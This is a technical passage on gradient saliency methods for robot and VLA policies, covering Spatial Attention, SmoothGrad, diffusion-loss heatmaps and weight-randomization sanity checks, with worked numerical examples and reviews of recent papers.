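More draws may not reveal a pixel that can switch the action between two modes, or separate kinds of action. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (a = −1) or on the right (a = +1). Let x be the change in one pixel from its current value, and let the sampler, with noise z, send the robot right if z + x is above 0.05 and left if it is below −0.05, with the action changing linearly in between. Raising x from 0 to 0.5 increases the probability of passing on the right from 50 to 69 percent, so the pixel has a large effect on which side the robot takes.

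For a fixed draw z, the gradient is 20 if z lies on the ramp and zero otherwise. About 4 percent of draws lie on the ramp, so the average over all draws is 0.80, which is the correct gradient of the mean action. But there is a 44 percent chance that 20 draws all give the pixel a gradient of zero. If the ramp were a sudden jump, every draw would give zero.

Steep ramps of this kind are hard to avoid. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sampler whose output changes only gently with the noise cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated modes. To cover them, the sampler needs either sharp transitions or a region of noise that it maps to actions between the modes. In the example, the draws on the ramp are the ones that steer the robot towards the obstacle, so good training would tend to make the ramp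 narrower and the pixel harder to find.

This problem may be rare on common benchmarks. Pan and colleagues looked for distinct modes where they seemed most likely, including a position in Push-T from which going left or right is equally good. All the sampled trajectories went to the same side, and the kitchen task and Tool Hang showed no distinct clusters either. Datres and colleagues also found little multimodality in standard simulation benchmarks, although their experiments with synthetic navigation and a physical robot did involve distinct modes. The problem could well occur with demonstrations from several people in a real kitchen.

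A policy that always goes to one side can have the same problem, because the image may determine which side. If a small shift of the block would send every trajectory the other way, the pixels that show the block's position can still have a gradient near zero at the current image for every noise draw. Finding these pixels requires a larger change to the image. The analyst can alter the region, reuse the same noise draws and count how many actions change sides. In the obstacle example, 19 percent of actions change sides when x goes from 0 to 0.5.

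### Spatial Attention

Instead of differentiating a sampled action, one can differentiate its probability. Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, do this to decide how many actions of a chunk a robot should execute before it looks again. Despite its name, their quantity has nothing to do with attention weights. The name comes from minimum-attention control, which measures how strongly a control law reacts to changes in state and time. To compute Spatial Attention, one differentiates log p(a | x) with respect to the observation x, squares the length of that gradient and averages the result:

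Att(x) = E[‖∇ₓ log p(a | x)‖²],

where the average runs over actions from the policy's distribution at x.

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ(x) and constant covariance Σ, the gradient for one action is JᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ), where J is the Jacobian of the mean. The average of (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ is Σ, so the expected squared norm is

Att(x) = tr(Σ⁻¹JJᵀΣ⁻¹Σ) = tr(JᵀΣ⁻¹J).

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu et al., 2026) derives the matrix inside the trace, which is the Fisher information of the action distribution with respect to the input. The previous section showed that the log-likelihood gradient is zero at the mean action, but here each sampled action contributes a squared gradient, so the contributions do not cancel.

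With the earlier pixel columns (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.6) and a width of 0.05 for both components, the formula gives (0.04 + 0.36)/0.0025 = 160. One pixel contributes 16 and the other 144. These contributions could form a map, but the trace adds them up, so Spatial Attention yields one number per moment. A high value means that the observation matters at that moment, but it doesn't show which part of the image matters. The value can also rise without a stronger response in the mean action. Halving the width to 0.025 with the same J raises it to 640, because the same shift is then larger relative to the width.

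The quantity also reflects changes in the mode probabilities. In the obstacle example with a sudden jump, the gradient of the sampled action is zero for every draw, but the pixel still contributes about 0.64 by changing the probability of passing on the right.

Park and colleagues cannot compute the log-likelihood gradient directly, since a diffusion policy provides no explicit probability density and its network estimates gradients with respect to the action, not the observation. They use Bayes' rule:

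∇ₓ log p(a | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | a) − ∇ₓ log p(x).

The method trains two auxiliary score networks on the demonstrations, one for observations given the action and one for observations alone, and takes the difference of their outputs. For camera images, it computes this difference in the compressed representation of a variational autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images), partly because many pixels are irrelevant to the task. Another network forecasts the values over the coming action chunk, and the robot takes a new observation once their running total, after a power transformation, passes a threshold.

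The estimator therefore uses a model of the demonstrations to measure how strongly the demonstrated actions depend on the observation. This suits a timing rule that has to work with any policy. It is less suitable for explaining a particular policy, because the auxiliary networks would be the same whether the policy tracks the cup or has learned to ignore it.

Christie and colleagues estimate the same gradient from the policy's own denoising loss, the error it makes when it removes noise from an action. They sample actions without tracking gradients, add fresh noise to them and differentiate the loss with respect to the input, so they never differentiate through the sampler. This takes one forward and one backward pass for each pair of sampled action and noise draw. Their inputs were state vectors, but the method could in principle give a map over pixels. They point out that with a limited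 number of draws, the result includes the variance of the estimate. On an image, this would brighten irrelevant pixels and could make a map look more diffuse than it should.

In Tool Hang, Spatial Attention rose when the robot grasped and inserted the objects, so the robot observed more often then. This fits the aim of the method, but under the Gaussian formula the rise could come from a more sensitive mean action or merely from more uniform actions by the demonstrators. Park and colleagues tested four samplers, each on 20 checkpoints with 100 episodes per checkpoint, and kept the average number of executed actions near 32. The table gives the success rates on Tool Hang in percent.

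| Sampler | State input, fixed | State input, adaptive | Images, fixed | Images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 100 steps | 47 | 57 | 61 | 75 |
| Diffusion, 16 steps | 47 | 57 | 63 | 78 |
| Consistency policy, 3 steps | 42 | 53 | 49 | 62 |
| Consistency policy, 1 step | 27 | 46 | 36 | 48 |

Standard deviations across checkpoints were roughly 3 to 8 points. The gains were 5 to 7 points on Square, another precise task, and at most 2 on two easy tasks with little room for improvement. On a real arm that had to grasp a cube moving on a slider, success rose from 42 to 92 percent in 50 trials, with an average of 8.3 executed actions against 8. That policy received the cube's estimated pose instead of images. All the comparisons were with fixed horizons, so a simple rule such as looking more often near an object might have achieved some of the same gain.

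### The diffusion loss as a target

In *PointMapPolicy*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced image heatmaps for a diffusion policy. The policy takes colour images, grids of 3D coordinates or both, and denoises an action chunk in four steps. It predicts no categories, so they applied Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to the diffusion loss. They computed the heatmaps at the last convolutional block of the image encoder for three simulated kitchen tasks, with three camera views each. The heatmaps often highlighted the gripper, the object or the goal location, and Jia and colleagues describe these as the regions with the greatest impact on the predicted actions.

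The loss measures something else. Up to a weight, it is

L = ‖D(ā + ε, x, σ) − ā‖²,

where ā is a reference action chunk, normally a demonstrated one, ε is noise of size σ and D is the network's attempt to recover ā. Its gradient at pixel p is

2(D − ā) · ∂D/∂xₚ.

As with the log-likelihood of a demonstrated action, the policy's error determines the direction. If D recovers ā exactly, the map is zero everywhere, however much the image contributed to the recovery. This similarity is expected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the denoising loss can stand in for the log-likelihood because the loss is related to a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The map therefore reflects how well the policy reproduces the reference action, not what determines the action it samples.

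Heatmaps may also differ with the noise level σ. If the actions for an image follow a Gaussian of width d, shifting their mean moves the output of the best possible D by a fraction σ²/(σ² + d²) of the shift. For d = 0.5, this fraction is nearly 1 at σ = 80, the highest level Jia and colleagues use, but about 1 percent at σ = 0.05, where the noisy action is already close to the clean one.

As with Grad-CAM, the sign of the target also matters. With L as the target, Grad-CAM++ keeps features that would increase the error if they were stronger, and with −L it keeps those that would reduce it. Jia and colleagues show heatmaps for a policy that uses colour images and one that uses coordinates. Their average success rates over 16 tasks were 40 and 49 percent respectively, so differences between the heatmaps may again come from different errors. Differentiating an action output, as *Act to See,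 See to Act* does for the end-effector's position, removes the dependence on the error.

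## SmoothGrad and the noise in raw gradient maps

Even with a suitable action score, the raw gradient map of a trained network usually looks speckled, with bright and dark pixels alternating over the object, the table and the background. Neighboring pixels often have opposite signs. "Noise" here means that the derivative at one exact image may describe little beyond that image, even though backpropagation computes it correctly.

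### Origins in image classification

Daniel Smilkov and colleagues at Google introduced SmoothGrad in 2017. They took a photograph and a copy with noise too weak for people to see, and followed the derivative of the class score at one pixel while moving gradually from the photograph to the copy. The derivative fluctuated strongly although the picture looked the same throughout. They suggested that the speckle comes from such meaningless local variations, and proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the image,

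M(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇s(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is a new image of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the settings by eye, comparing maps of the same photographs at several noise levels and sample counts. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the best balance between a sharp map and a recognizable object, and they saw little change beyond about 50 copies. Researchers in reinforcement learning have used similar values. With 20 copies each, Xing and colleagues used σ = 0.15, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used σ = 0.1. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare with, so their advice is based on how maps of image classifiers look and may not suit a policy whose output has to be accurate to a few millimetres.

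### A ripple in the action score

A function of one pixel value x is enough to show how the speckle arises. Let the action score be

s(x) = x + 0.02 sin(200x).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises by about 1, and the sine never moves it by more than 0.02. The derivative is

s′(x) = 1 + 4 cos(200x),

so the ripple contributes up to 4 to a gradient whose trend is 1. At x = 0 the gradient is 5. At x = 0.0157, half a ripple further on, it is −3. An 8-bit camera could hardly tell these two values apart, since they differ by four of its 256 grey levels.

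Both derivatives are correct for very small changes. Raising x from 0 to 0.001 raises the score by 0.00497, a ratio of almost 5. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 raises the score by 0.118, a ratio of about 1.2. The vanilla gradient gives the first ratio, but someone who wants to know how the robot reacts to visible changes needs the second.

A common activation function, ReLU, passes positive inputs on and replaces negative ones with zero. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel note in *Saliency Clouds* (2022) that this makes the output not continuously differentiable. A network of ReLU units is linear within small regions of image space, and its gradient jumps where the image crosses from one region into another. Zhou, Ma and colleagues offer a related explanation for the noise in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024). The gradient measures a pixel's contribution only if the remainder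 of the first-order Taylor expansion stays roughly constant around the image, which it doesn't in a rough function of many inputs.

Some of the texture in a gradient map has another cause and remains after averaging. In many VLA models, the first layer multiplies each image patch by the same matrix W to make a token. If g is the gradient of the action score with respect to that token, the gradient at the patch's pixels is Wᵀg. Adding noise to the image changes g but not W, so the fine pattern inside a patch partly reflects the filters in W, however many noisy copies are averaged. For a transformer, the total gradient magnitude per patch is therefore often more informative than the values at individual pixels. Convolutions can similarly leave a grid, because a 3-by-3 window that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times.

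### The gradient of a blurred score

Define the blurred score as the average of s over Gaussian noise of width σ:

s_σ(x) = E[s(x + ε)].

If s is continuous and bends only at kinks, as a ReLU network does, one can exchange the derivative and the average:

∇s_σ(x) = E[∇s(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side with n samples, so a SmoothGrad map approximates the vanilla gradient map of the blurred score rather than the original. Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and converges as n grows. The limit depends only on the shape and width of the noise. SmoothGrad blurs the score over pixel values, not positions in the picture, so it doesn't smear the map across neighbouring pixels.

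For the example, the average of cos(200(x + ε)) is cos(200x) multiplied by exp(−200²σ²/2), which gives

s_σ′(x) = 1 + 4 exp(−20,000σ²) cos(200x).

The trend's contribution stays at 1 for every σ, while the ripple's largest contribution falls from 4 to 0.54 at σ = 0.01 and to about 0.001 at σ = 0.02. Noise with σ = 0.02, or about five grey levels, is therefore enough to remove the ripple from the limit.

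When the score jumps, the average of its gradients no longer equals the gradient of its average. For example, if a gripper command switches from 0 to 1 as x passes 0.5, its gradient is zero on both sides. SmoothGrad therefore returns zero for any number of samples, even though the blurred command has a slope of 0.4/σ at x = 0.5. Differentiating the network's output before it is converted to 0 or 1 avoids the problem.

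Zhou and colleagues also derive two variants from the same formula. NoiseGrad multiplies the network's weights by random factors close to 1 and leaves the image unchanged, while FusionGrad varies both the weights and the image. Their drawback for a robot is that they average over many networks with slightly different weights, only one of which controls the arm.

### More samples or more noise

Increasing σ makes a map look smoother by blurring the score more, while increasing n does so by reducing the sampling error in the averaged gradient. In the example at σ = 0.02, the blurred score has almost no ripple left, but the individual gradients still vary between −3 and 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Averaging 50 of them leaves a standard error of 0.4, so an estimate of the blurred score's slope could easily come out at 0.6 or 1.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 800 samples.

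A larger σ instead changes the function that the map describes. Suppose the score also contains the term 0.1 sin(10x), which moves the action five times as far as the ripple does and varies over visible differences in brightness. Its slope at x = 0 is 1. Blurring keeps 98 percent of that slope at σ = 0.02 but only 32 percent at σ = 0.15, a value in the middle of the recommended range. Averaging more samples does not recover the rest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, similarly calls SmoothGrad a slightly less precise local attribution than the vanilla gradient.

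The one-pixel numbers do not carry over directly to whole images. If a ripple depends on many pixels at once, as in sin(k · x), the blur multiplies its slope by exp(−‖k‖²σ²/2), where ‖k‖ is the length of the vector k. A ripple with a frequency of 20 in each of 100 pixels has ‖k‖ = 200, so it fades at the same σ as the ripple in the example, although a ripple with a frequency of 20 in only one pixel would need a σ ten times as large. One has to find a suitable σ for a trained policy by trial.

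The noisy copies are also not close to the original in Euclidean distance. With 150,528 values per image and σ = 0.15, the typical distance is 0.15 × √150,528, or about 58. By comparison, changing all the colour values in a 50-by-50-pixel patch by 0.5, enough to turn a white cup mid-grey, moves the image a distance of about 43. A policy trained only on clean camera images may not recognize the noisy image, even though a person would.

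Independent noise in each pixel barely changes the total evidence for an object. The policy described earlier moves its hand 20 millimetres whenever the total evidence for a cup, E, is at least 1. If 900 white pixels contribute 1/300 each, then E = 3. Noise with σ = 0.15 in each pixel changes E by a standard deviation of only 0.015, because the errors average out over the cup. E therefore stays far above 1, every noisy copy has a gradient of zero on the cup, and the SmoothGrad map is as dark there as the vanilla map.

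Gaussian noise also pushes pixels outside the valid range of 0 to 1. At σ = 0.15, half of all samples of a black pixel fall below 0, and a quarter of the samples of a pixel at 0.9 exceed 1. The network then receives values that no camera can produce. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples, and estimates their proportion at up to 12.62 percent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends keeping each noisy image within the valid range.

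Clipping the values does this, but noise can then only brighten a black pixel, by 0.06 on average at σ = 0.15, so the noisy samples are no longer centered on the actual image. If the analyst also differentiates through the clipping operation, half the samples of a black pixel contribute a gradient of zero, and a black gripper would look about half as bright in the saliency map as it should. Taking the derivative with respect to the clipped image avoids this second effect.

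### Signed gradients, magnitudes and squares

SmoothGrad as defined above averages gradients with their signs, and the analyst takes magnitudes only afterwards. Averaging magnitudes or squares instead gives quite different maps. For squares, let gᵢ be the gradient at one pixel in the i-th noisy copy and ḡ the mean of these gradients. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ² = ḡ² + (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)².

The mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. The signed average removes the ripple because positive and negative slopes cancel. Squared slopes are never negative, so the variance stays in the map however large n is. In the example, the trend contributes 1 to the mean square and the ripple contributes 8.

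An example shows how this affects a gradient share. An image has 100 pixels, 5 of them on a cup, and the action score is a sum of one term per pixel. Every pixel's term includes the ripple, at a random point in its cycle, but only the cup pixels' terms include the trend. The table gives the expected values at σ = 0.02.

| Map | Cup pixel | Other pixel | Cup's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
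| Vanilla gradient, magnitude | 2.63 | 2.55 | 5% |
| Signed average of 50, then magnitude | 1.00 | 0.32 | 14% |
| Signed average of 800, then magnitude | 1.00 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Average of magnitudes | 2.63 | 2.55 | 5% |
| Average of squares | 9 | 8 | 6% |

Only the cup has any lasting effect on this action, yet its share of the gradient magnitude in the vanilla map is no larger than its share of the image area. With 50 samples, the cup is three times as bright as its surroundings, but 86 percent of the total magnitude still lies outside it. That 86 percent is sampling error, which is positive everywhere because the map takes the magnitude. A gradient share therefore depends on the number of samples n, and comparing two policies requires the same n and noise level σ for both. Even then, a policy with a rougher score will get a lower share on the cup.

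One can remove this floor on average by splitting the noisy copies into two halves, averaging the signed gradients in each half and multiplying the two averages pixel by pixel. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected product is the square of the blurred gradient, with no variance term. The products at individual pixels can be negative and vary a good deal, so the method works better for regions than for single pixels.

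Averaging squared gradients does help to detect pixels whose signed gradients cancel. If s = 5(x − 0.5)² and the pixel is at 0.5, brightening or darkening it by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05. The signed average is zero for every σ because the slopes on the two sides cancel, while the mean square at σ = 0.1 is 1. A map of mean squares therefore keeps pixels at which the action responds to a change in either direction, but it also keeps the ripples that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. Drawing the squared mean and the variance as separate maps shows which of them makes a region bright.

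### Applying SmoothGrad to a robot policy

The first step is to hold everything constant except the pixels. The joint readings and the instruction stay the same for all noisy copies, and a diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from the same draw of sampling noise for each copy. Otherwise the map mixes the effect of the image noise with differences between sampled actions.

The analyst then computes the direction of the action score once, at the unaltered image, and uses it for every copy. For a single gradient of the action's length, holding the direction constant while differentiating, as Zhao and colleagues do, made no difference. With many copies, it matters which image the direction comes from. Suppose the hand is about to move only 1 millimetre forward, and the noise in the images changes this movement by a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The hand would move backwards in 31 percent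 of the copies. If each copy uses its own direction, a pixel with a constant effect of 0.2 on forward motion gets −0.2 in those copies and 0.2 in the others, so its average falls to about 0.08. If every copy uses the direction from the unaltered image, the average stays at 0.2.

For a map of column norms, one averages the signed Jacobian over the copies and then takes the norm. With random projections, each random vector has to stay the same for all n copies, because drawing a new vector for each copy and averaging the squares would bring back the variance.

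The noise width σ should be in the same units as the network's input image. Noise of 15 percent of the range means σ = 0.15 for pixel values from 0 to 1, 0.30 for values from −1 to 1, and 38 for values from 0 to 255. Copying "σ = 0.15" from a paper into a policy with inputs from −1 to 1 halves the noise relative to the pixel range, without any warning.

A useful check before drawing a map is to run the policy on the noisy images and measure how far the actions move, with each component scaled as for the column norm. If the mean action hardly changes, the blurred score still describes roughly the same behavior. If a reach of 20 millimetres shrinks to 3, the map mostly explains what the policy does with images it cannot interpret, and σ is too large. A stricter check is to test whether the robot can still complete the task with noisy images.

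Finally, the analyst repeats the calculation for several values of σ, such as 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 of the range, and increases n at each until two maps from separate sets of noisy copies agree. Disagreement between those two maps is sampling error, while differences that remain between values of σ reflect changes in the smoothed function. A region that is bright at only one σ provides weak evidence. For a flow-matching policy, one map at one σ takes 2,500 forward and backward evaluations of the action expert with fifty copies, five draws of sampling noise and ten refinement steps.

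### Uses in control

Few researchers have applied plain SmoothGrad to the continuous actions of a robot. The closest case among published policies is in *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (Dunion and Albrecht, 2024), which trained simulated arms on several cameras so that they could later work with any one of them. Each camera image passes through a shared encoder, which learns features that are similar for all cameras, and a private encoder, which learns features specific to one camera. The policy turns both sets of features into a movement of the hand and a gripper command.

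To see what each encoder had picked up, Dunion and Albrecht combined SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a baseline image b, here entirely black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. The attribution of pixel p is

(xₚ − bₚ) × (average of ∂s/∂xₚ along the line).

The attributions of all pixels add up to s(x) − s(b). Integrated Gradients can therefore highlight a cup that both vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad miss. In the 20-millimetre example, the evidence E rises from 0 to 3 along the line, the gradient is positive for the first third of it, and the cup's pixels together receive the full 20 millimetres. However, a pixel that is black in the image receives no attribution, because xₚ − bₚ is zero. The line also passes through half-darkened scenes, which a robot does not normally see.

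Dunion and Albrecht computed these attributions for five noisy copies and averaged their squares, a variant called SmoothGrad-Squared. They measured the effect of each pixel on each feature this way, weighted the results by that feature's attribution to the policy's output, and summed the absolute values. The shared maps highlighted things visible to every camera, such as the goal position. The private maps highlighted the hand in the view from the arm and the edge of the table in the front view.

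These maps are more credible as descriptions of the features than of the action. By the identity above, averaging squares retains the variance, and using more than five copies would not have reduced it. Squares and absolute values also prevent effects from cancelling between features. If the action depends on z₁ − z₂ and a pixel raises both features equally, the pixel is bright on the map although it has no effect on the action. There is some evidence that the private features mattered little in the point-reaching task, since it was the only task in which a policy trained with only the shared encoder did not do worse than the full method. Dunion and Albrecht warn that such attributions can fail to improve on random guessing about a model's behavior, citing a recent result by Bilodeau and colleagues.

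Mulawade and colleagues compared vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on an agent that reconstructs the paths of protons through a detector. At each detector layer, the agent takes a discrete action, choosing which recorded hit continues the path. Its inputs are quantities such as deposited energy, position and angle, rather than pixels, and they have different ranges. Noise with a single σ would have swamped some inputs and left others almost unchanged, so the researchers set σ to 2 percent of each variable's range and averaged the gradients over 100 noisy copies. A robot policy needs the same adjustment if the analyst wants to smooth over joint readings as well as the image.

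The vanilla gradients were high for neighbouring hits in a few layers, and SmoothGrad largely removed these fluctuations. Summed over the hits, the smoothed maps gave most weight to the distance r and the angle φ relative to the previous hit, which physicists consider the most important features for tracking. This agreement is encouraging, but it compares the map with experts' expectations, not with the agent's behaviour. SmoothGrad ranked φ first, whereas Integrated Gradients ranked r first.

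Some other uses of SmoothGrad in control take the gradient of something other than the action. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies it to an internal layer, so its maps show which pixels change that layer's features, whether or not those features affect the action. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses SmoothGrad on the VLA models OpenVLA and π0 to find adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker designs to make a robot that sees them fail its task.

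Wang and colleagues use the joint readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and the visual features to calculate where something resembling the arm does appear. The score is the discrepancy between the two. They average signed gradients of this score over noisy images, then sum the magnitudes over the three colour channels. The map is bright at the patch but also at the arm itself, so they exclude the arm's expected position. They then block the brightest image tokens in the vision encoder, a few at a time, until the discrepancy falls below a threshold or they reach a limit on the number of tokens.

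On one set of simulated tasks, a patch attack reduced π0's success rate from 95 to 12 percent, and the defence restored it to 84 percent. A real arm running OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. Because blocking the bright tokens restored the behaviour, the maps must often have highlighted the patch. But the experiment tested the whole defence, so it doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. The score also measures only where the features place the arm, so the map would not show which pixels determine how the arm moves.

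Raw action gradients remain common, and their noise affects how they should be read. Lee and colleagues differentiated the predicted hand motion with respect to both the colour images and the map of 3D coordinates. The coordinate gradient was concentrated on the target object, while the colour gradient was more spread out. The policy may draw on colours all over the scene. However, the table above shows that a ripple in the response to colour would produce the same spread even if only the target's colours had a lasting effect. Recomputing the colour map with more and more noisy copies would help distinguish these explanations, because extra copies reduce sampling error but not real dependence.

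### Training a policy for cleaner maps

Instead of smoothing the map, one can train the network so that its raw gradients are clean. Xing and colleagues do this with a teacher, the original policy, and a student that starts from random weights. For a set of stored images, they first compute the teacher's blur maps with the patch-blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The student then learns by minimizing

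(1/N) Σᵢ 1[Pᵢ ≤ λ] Gᵢ + α D.

Pᵢ is the teacher's blur saliency at pixel i and Gᵢ is the student's gradient saliency, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The indicator 1[Pᵢ ≤ λ] equals 1 where the blur saliency is at most λ = 0.1 and 0 elsewhere, so the first term penalizes gradients only at pixels where blurring barely affected the teacher. D measures how far the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's, and α is the weight on D.

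The method did well in Xing and colleagues' own tests. One was a simple grid game in which a red agent has to fetch a green object. They counted the agent and the object as important and the empty squares as unimportant, and measured the saliency on each over 10,000 images. The teacher's vanilla maps averaged 56 units of saliency on the important squares and 278 on the empty ones, while the student's averaged 73 and 0. The student scored close to the teacher in this game, in Breakout and in simulated driving. In the driving task, a new camera image arrived every 0.05 seconds. A vanilla gradient map took 0.002 seconds to compute and a blur map took 0.97, so only the gradient map could keep up.

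However, the clean map explains only the student. The teacher's gradients are as rough as before. The two networks agree on the actions they take in ordinary play, but they respond differently to small changes in the image. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the student was much more robust than the teacher to four kinds of adversarial attack, which work by making such changes. Anyone who wants to use the maps to explain a robot should therefore let the student control it.

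The zero gradient on the empty tiles also carries less information than it would for an ordinary policy, because the training penalized any gradient there. If the blur maps missed something that the teacher used, the training would have darkened it in the student's map too. The penalty also flattens the output only near the training images, so a student could still react strongly when a whole object disappears, as the policy with the 20-millimetre reach does. A dark region in the student's map therefore needs a masking test more than one in the map of a policy trained without the penalty.

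Xing and colleagues worked with action probabilities. For continuous actions, one could replace D with the squared difference between the two policies' mean actions, and Gᵢ with the column norm of the student's Jacobian. The method would be hardest to apply to demonstrations of precise tasks. A policy that inserts a peg, for example, has to respond to small shifts of an edge, and too strong a penalty would suppress that sensitivity.

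## Tests on image classifiers and game-playing agents

A saliency map can look clean without describing the network. A classical edge-detection filter, for example, outlines a cup sharply on any table without using a network. A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, and faithful if it reflects what the network's output depends on. Researchers have tested faithfulness on image classifiers and game-playing agents by changing the network to see whether the map changes, and by changing the scene to see whether the map predicts the agent's behaviour.

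### Replacing learned weights with random ones

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained classifier's output layer with random numbers and recomputed its maps, then randomized each layer below in turn until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomized single layers with the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

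They compared the new maps with the originals by two measures of structural similarity and by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the pixels identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random. Kim and Choi used a variant of this method on robot arms, so some of their maps may reflect the camera image more than the policy.

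In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained networks until they reproduced more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, and compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad maps both changed substantially. Overall, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM pass, but they don't place SmoothGrad in either the passing or the failing group. Since SmoothGrad averages vanilla gradients, we expect it to depend on the weights too. For a linear score w · x, both methods return w, so changing the weights changes the map.

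After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, the shape of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, and the map's magnitudes still correlated in rank with those of the original map. But the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradients are meaningless. The maps of Dunion and Albrecht's multi-camera policy also include the image as a factor.

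Even vanilla gradients can outline objects in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a single 3-by-3 filter. In a simpler example, an untrained network sums ReLU(2xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) along a row of pixels. On a uniform bright surface, every unit is active and each pixel has a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1. Where the brightness drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the unit that spans the edge receives 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7 and switches off. The pixel just before the edge then has a gradient of 2, twice the magnitude of its neighbours' gradients. A bright outline around a cup in a saliency map is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned anything about cups.

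### Criticism of the randomization test

A map passes the test simply by changing, and speckle changes very easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a common measure of structural similarity is expected to be lowest when two maps have zero covariance. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. This matters particularly for vanilla gradients. In the ripple example from the previous section, new weights would shift every ripple, so the map would change completely even if it had only ever shown ripples.

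Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the 30 regions of each photograph that were brightest in its saliency map, one after another, and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation found influential regions much better than vanilla gradients or Integrated Gradients did, although guided backpropagation had done worse than both in the randomization test. The ranking is less surprising given that a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, while blurring 30 regions is a large change. Still, it shows that a method's result in the randomization test is a poor guide to how well it finds influential regions.

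A map may also change little after randomization and still be faithful. In ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections, each block adds its result to a copy of its input. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the output, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones because the copy bypassed the random weights. The maps also stayed largely the same, as faithful maps should when the scores are so similar.

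Image features that strongly activate the lower layers also usually remain prominent when the layers above are random. This follows from a theorem of Binder and colleagues. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of equal size, and random weights connect both to the next layer. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3 percent. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

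The choice of pictures also affects the results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a photograph with one centred object has little else to highlight, so the maps of a trained and a random network may both correctly show the object. They put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a certain group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. Like vanilla gradients, it highlighted the relevant picture in the trained network and both pictures in a random one.

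The randomization test remains in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity between the maps before and after randomization to mean that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong regions.

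### Randomizing the action head of a policy

On a robot policy, the test starts with the action head, the layer that turns the network's last features into an action. Suppose a policy computes m action components in a single pass as a = Wz, where z is the vector of features and W the head's weights. The Jacobian column of pixel p is then Jₚ = Wzₚ′, where zₚ′ is the derivative of the features with respect to that pixel. If W is replaced by independent random entries with mean 0 and variance τ², the expected squared column norm is

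E‖Jₚ‖² = mτ²‖zₚ′‖².

The saliency map averaged over several random heads shows how strongly the features respond to each pixel, whether or not the trained head uses those features.

A policy might reach for a cup and ignore a bowl. If its features represent both objects but the head gives the bowl no weight, the trained map is dark on the bowl, while maps with random heads are bright on both objects, so the map passes the test. If an earlier layer has discarded the bowl, no head can recover it, and the map looks much the same after the head is randomized. The map is correct in both cases, so a map that stays the same when only the head is randomized has not yet failed the test. The analyst must also randomize the layers below.

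The analyst first fixes all the inputs and any sampling noise, and chooses an action score. The column norm works well, but the action's own direction doesn't, because randomizing the head changes the action and therefore its direction, which could change the map even if the method ignored the weights. The random weights should have about the same spread as the trained ones. Some networks start training with an output layer of zeros, and resetting the head to zeros would turn the whole map black. In a VLA model with a separate action expert, randomization then continues from the head through the action expert, the language model and the vision encoder.

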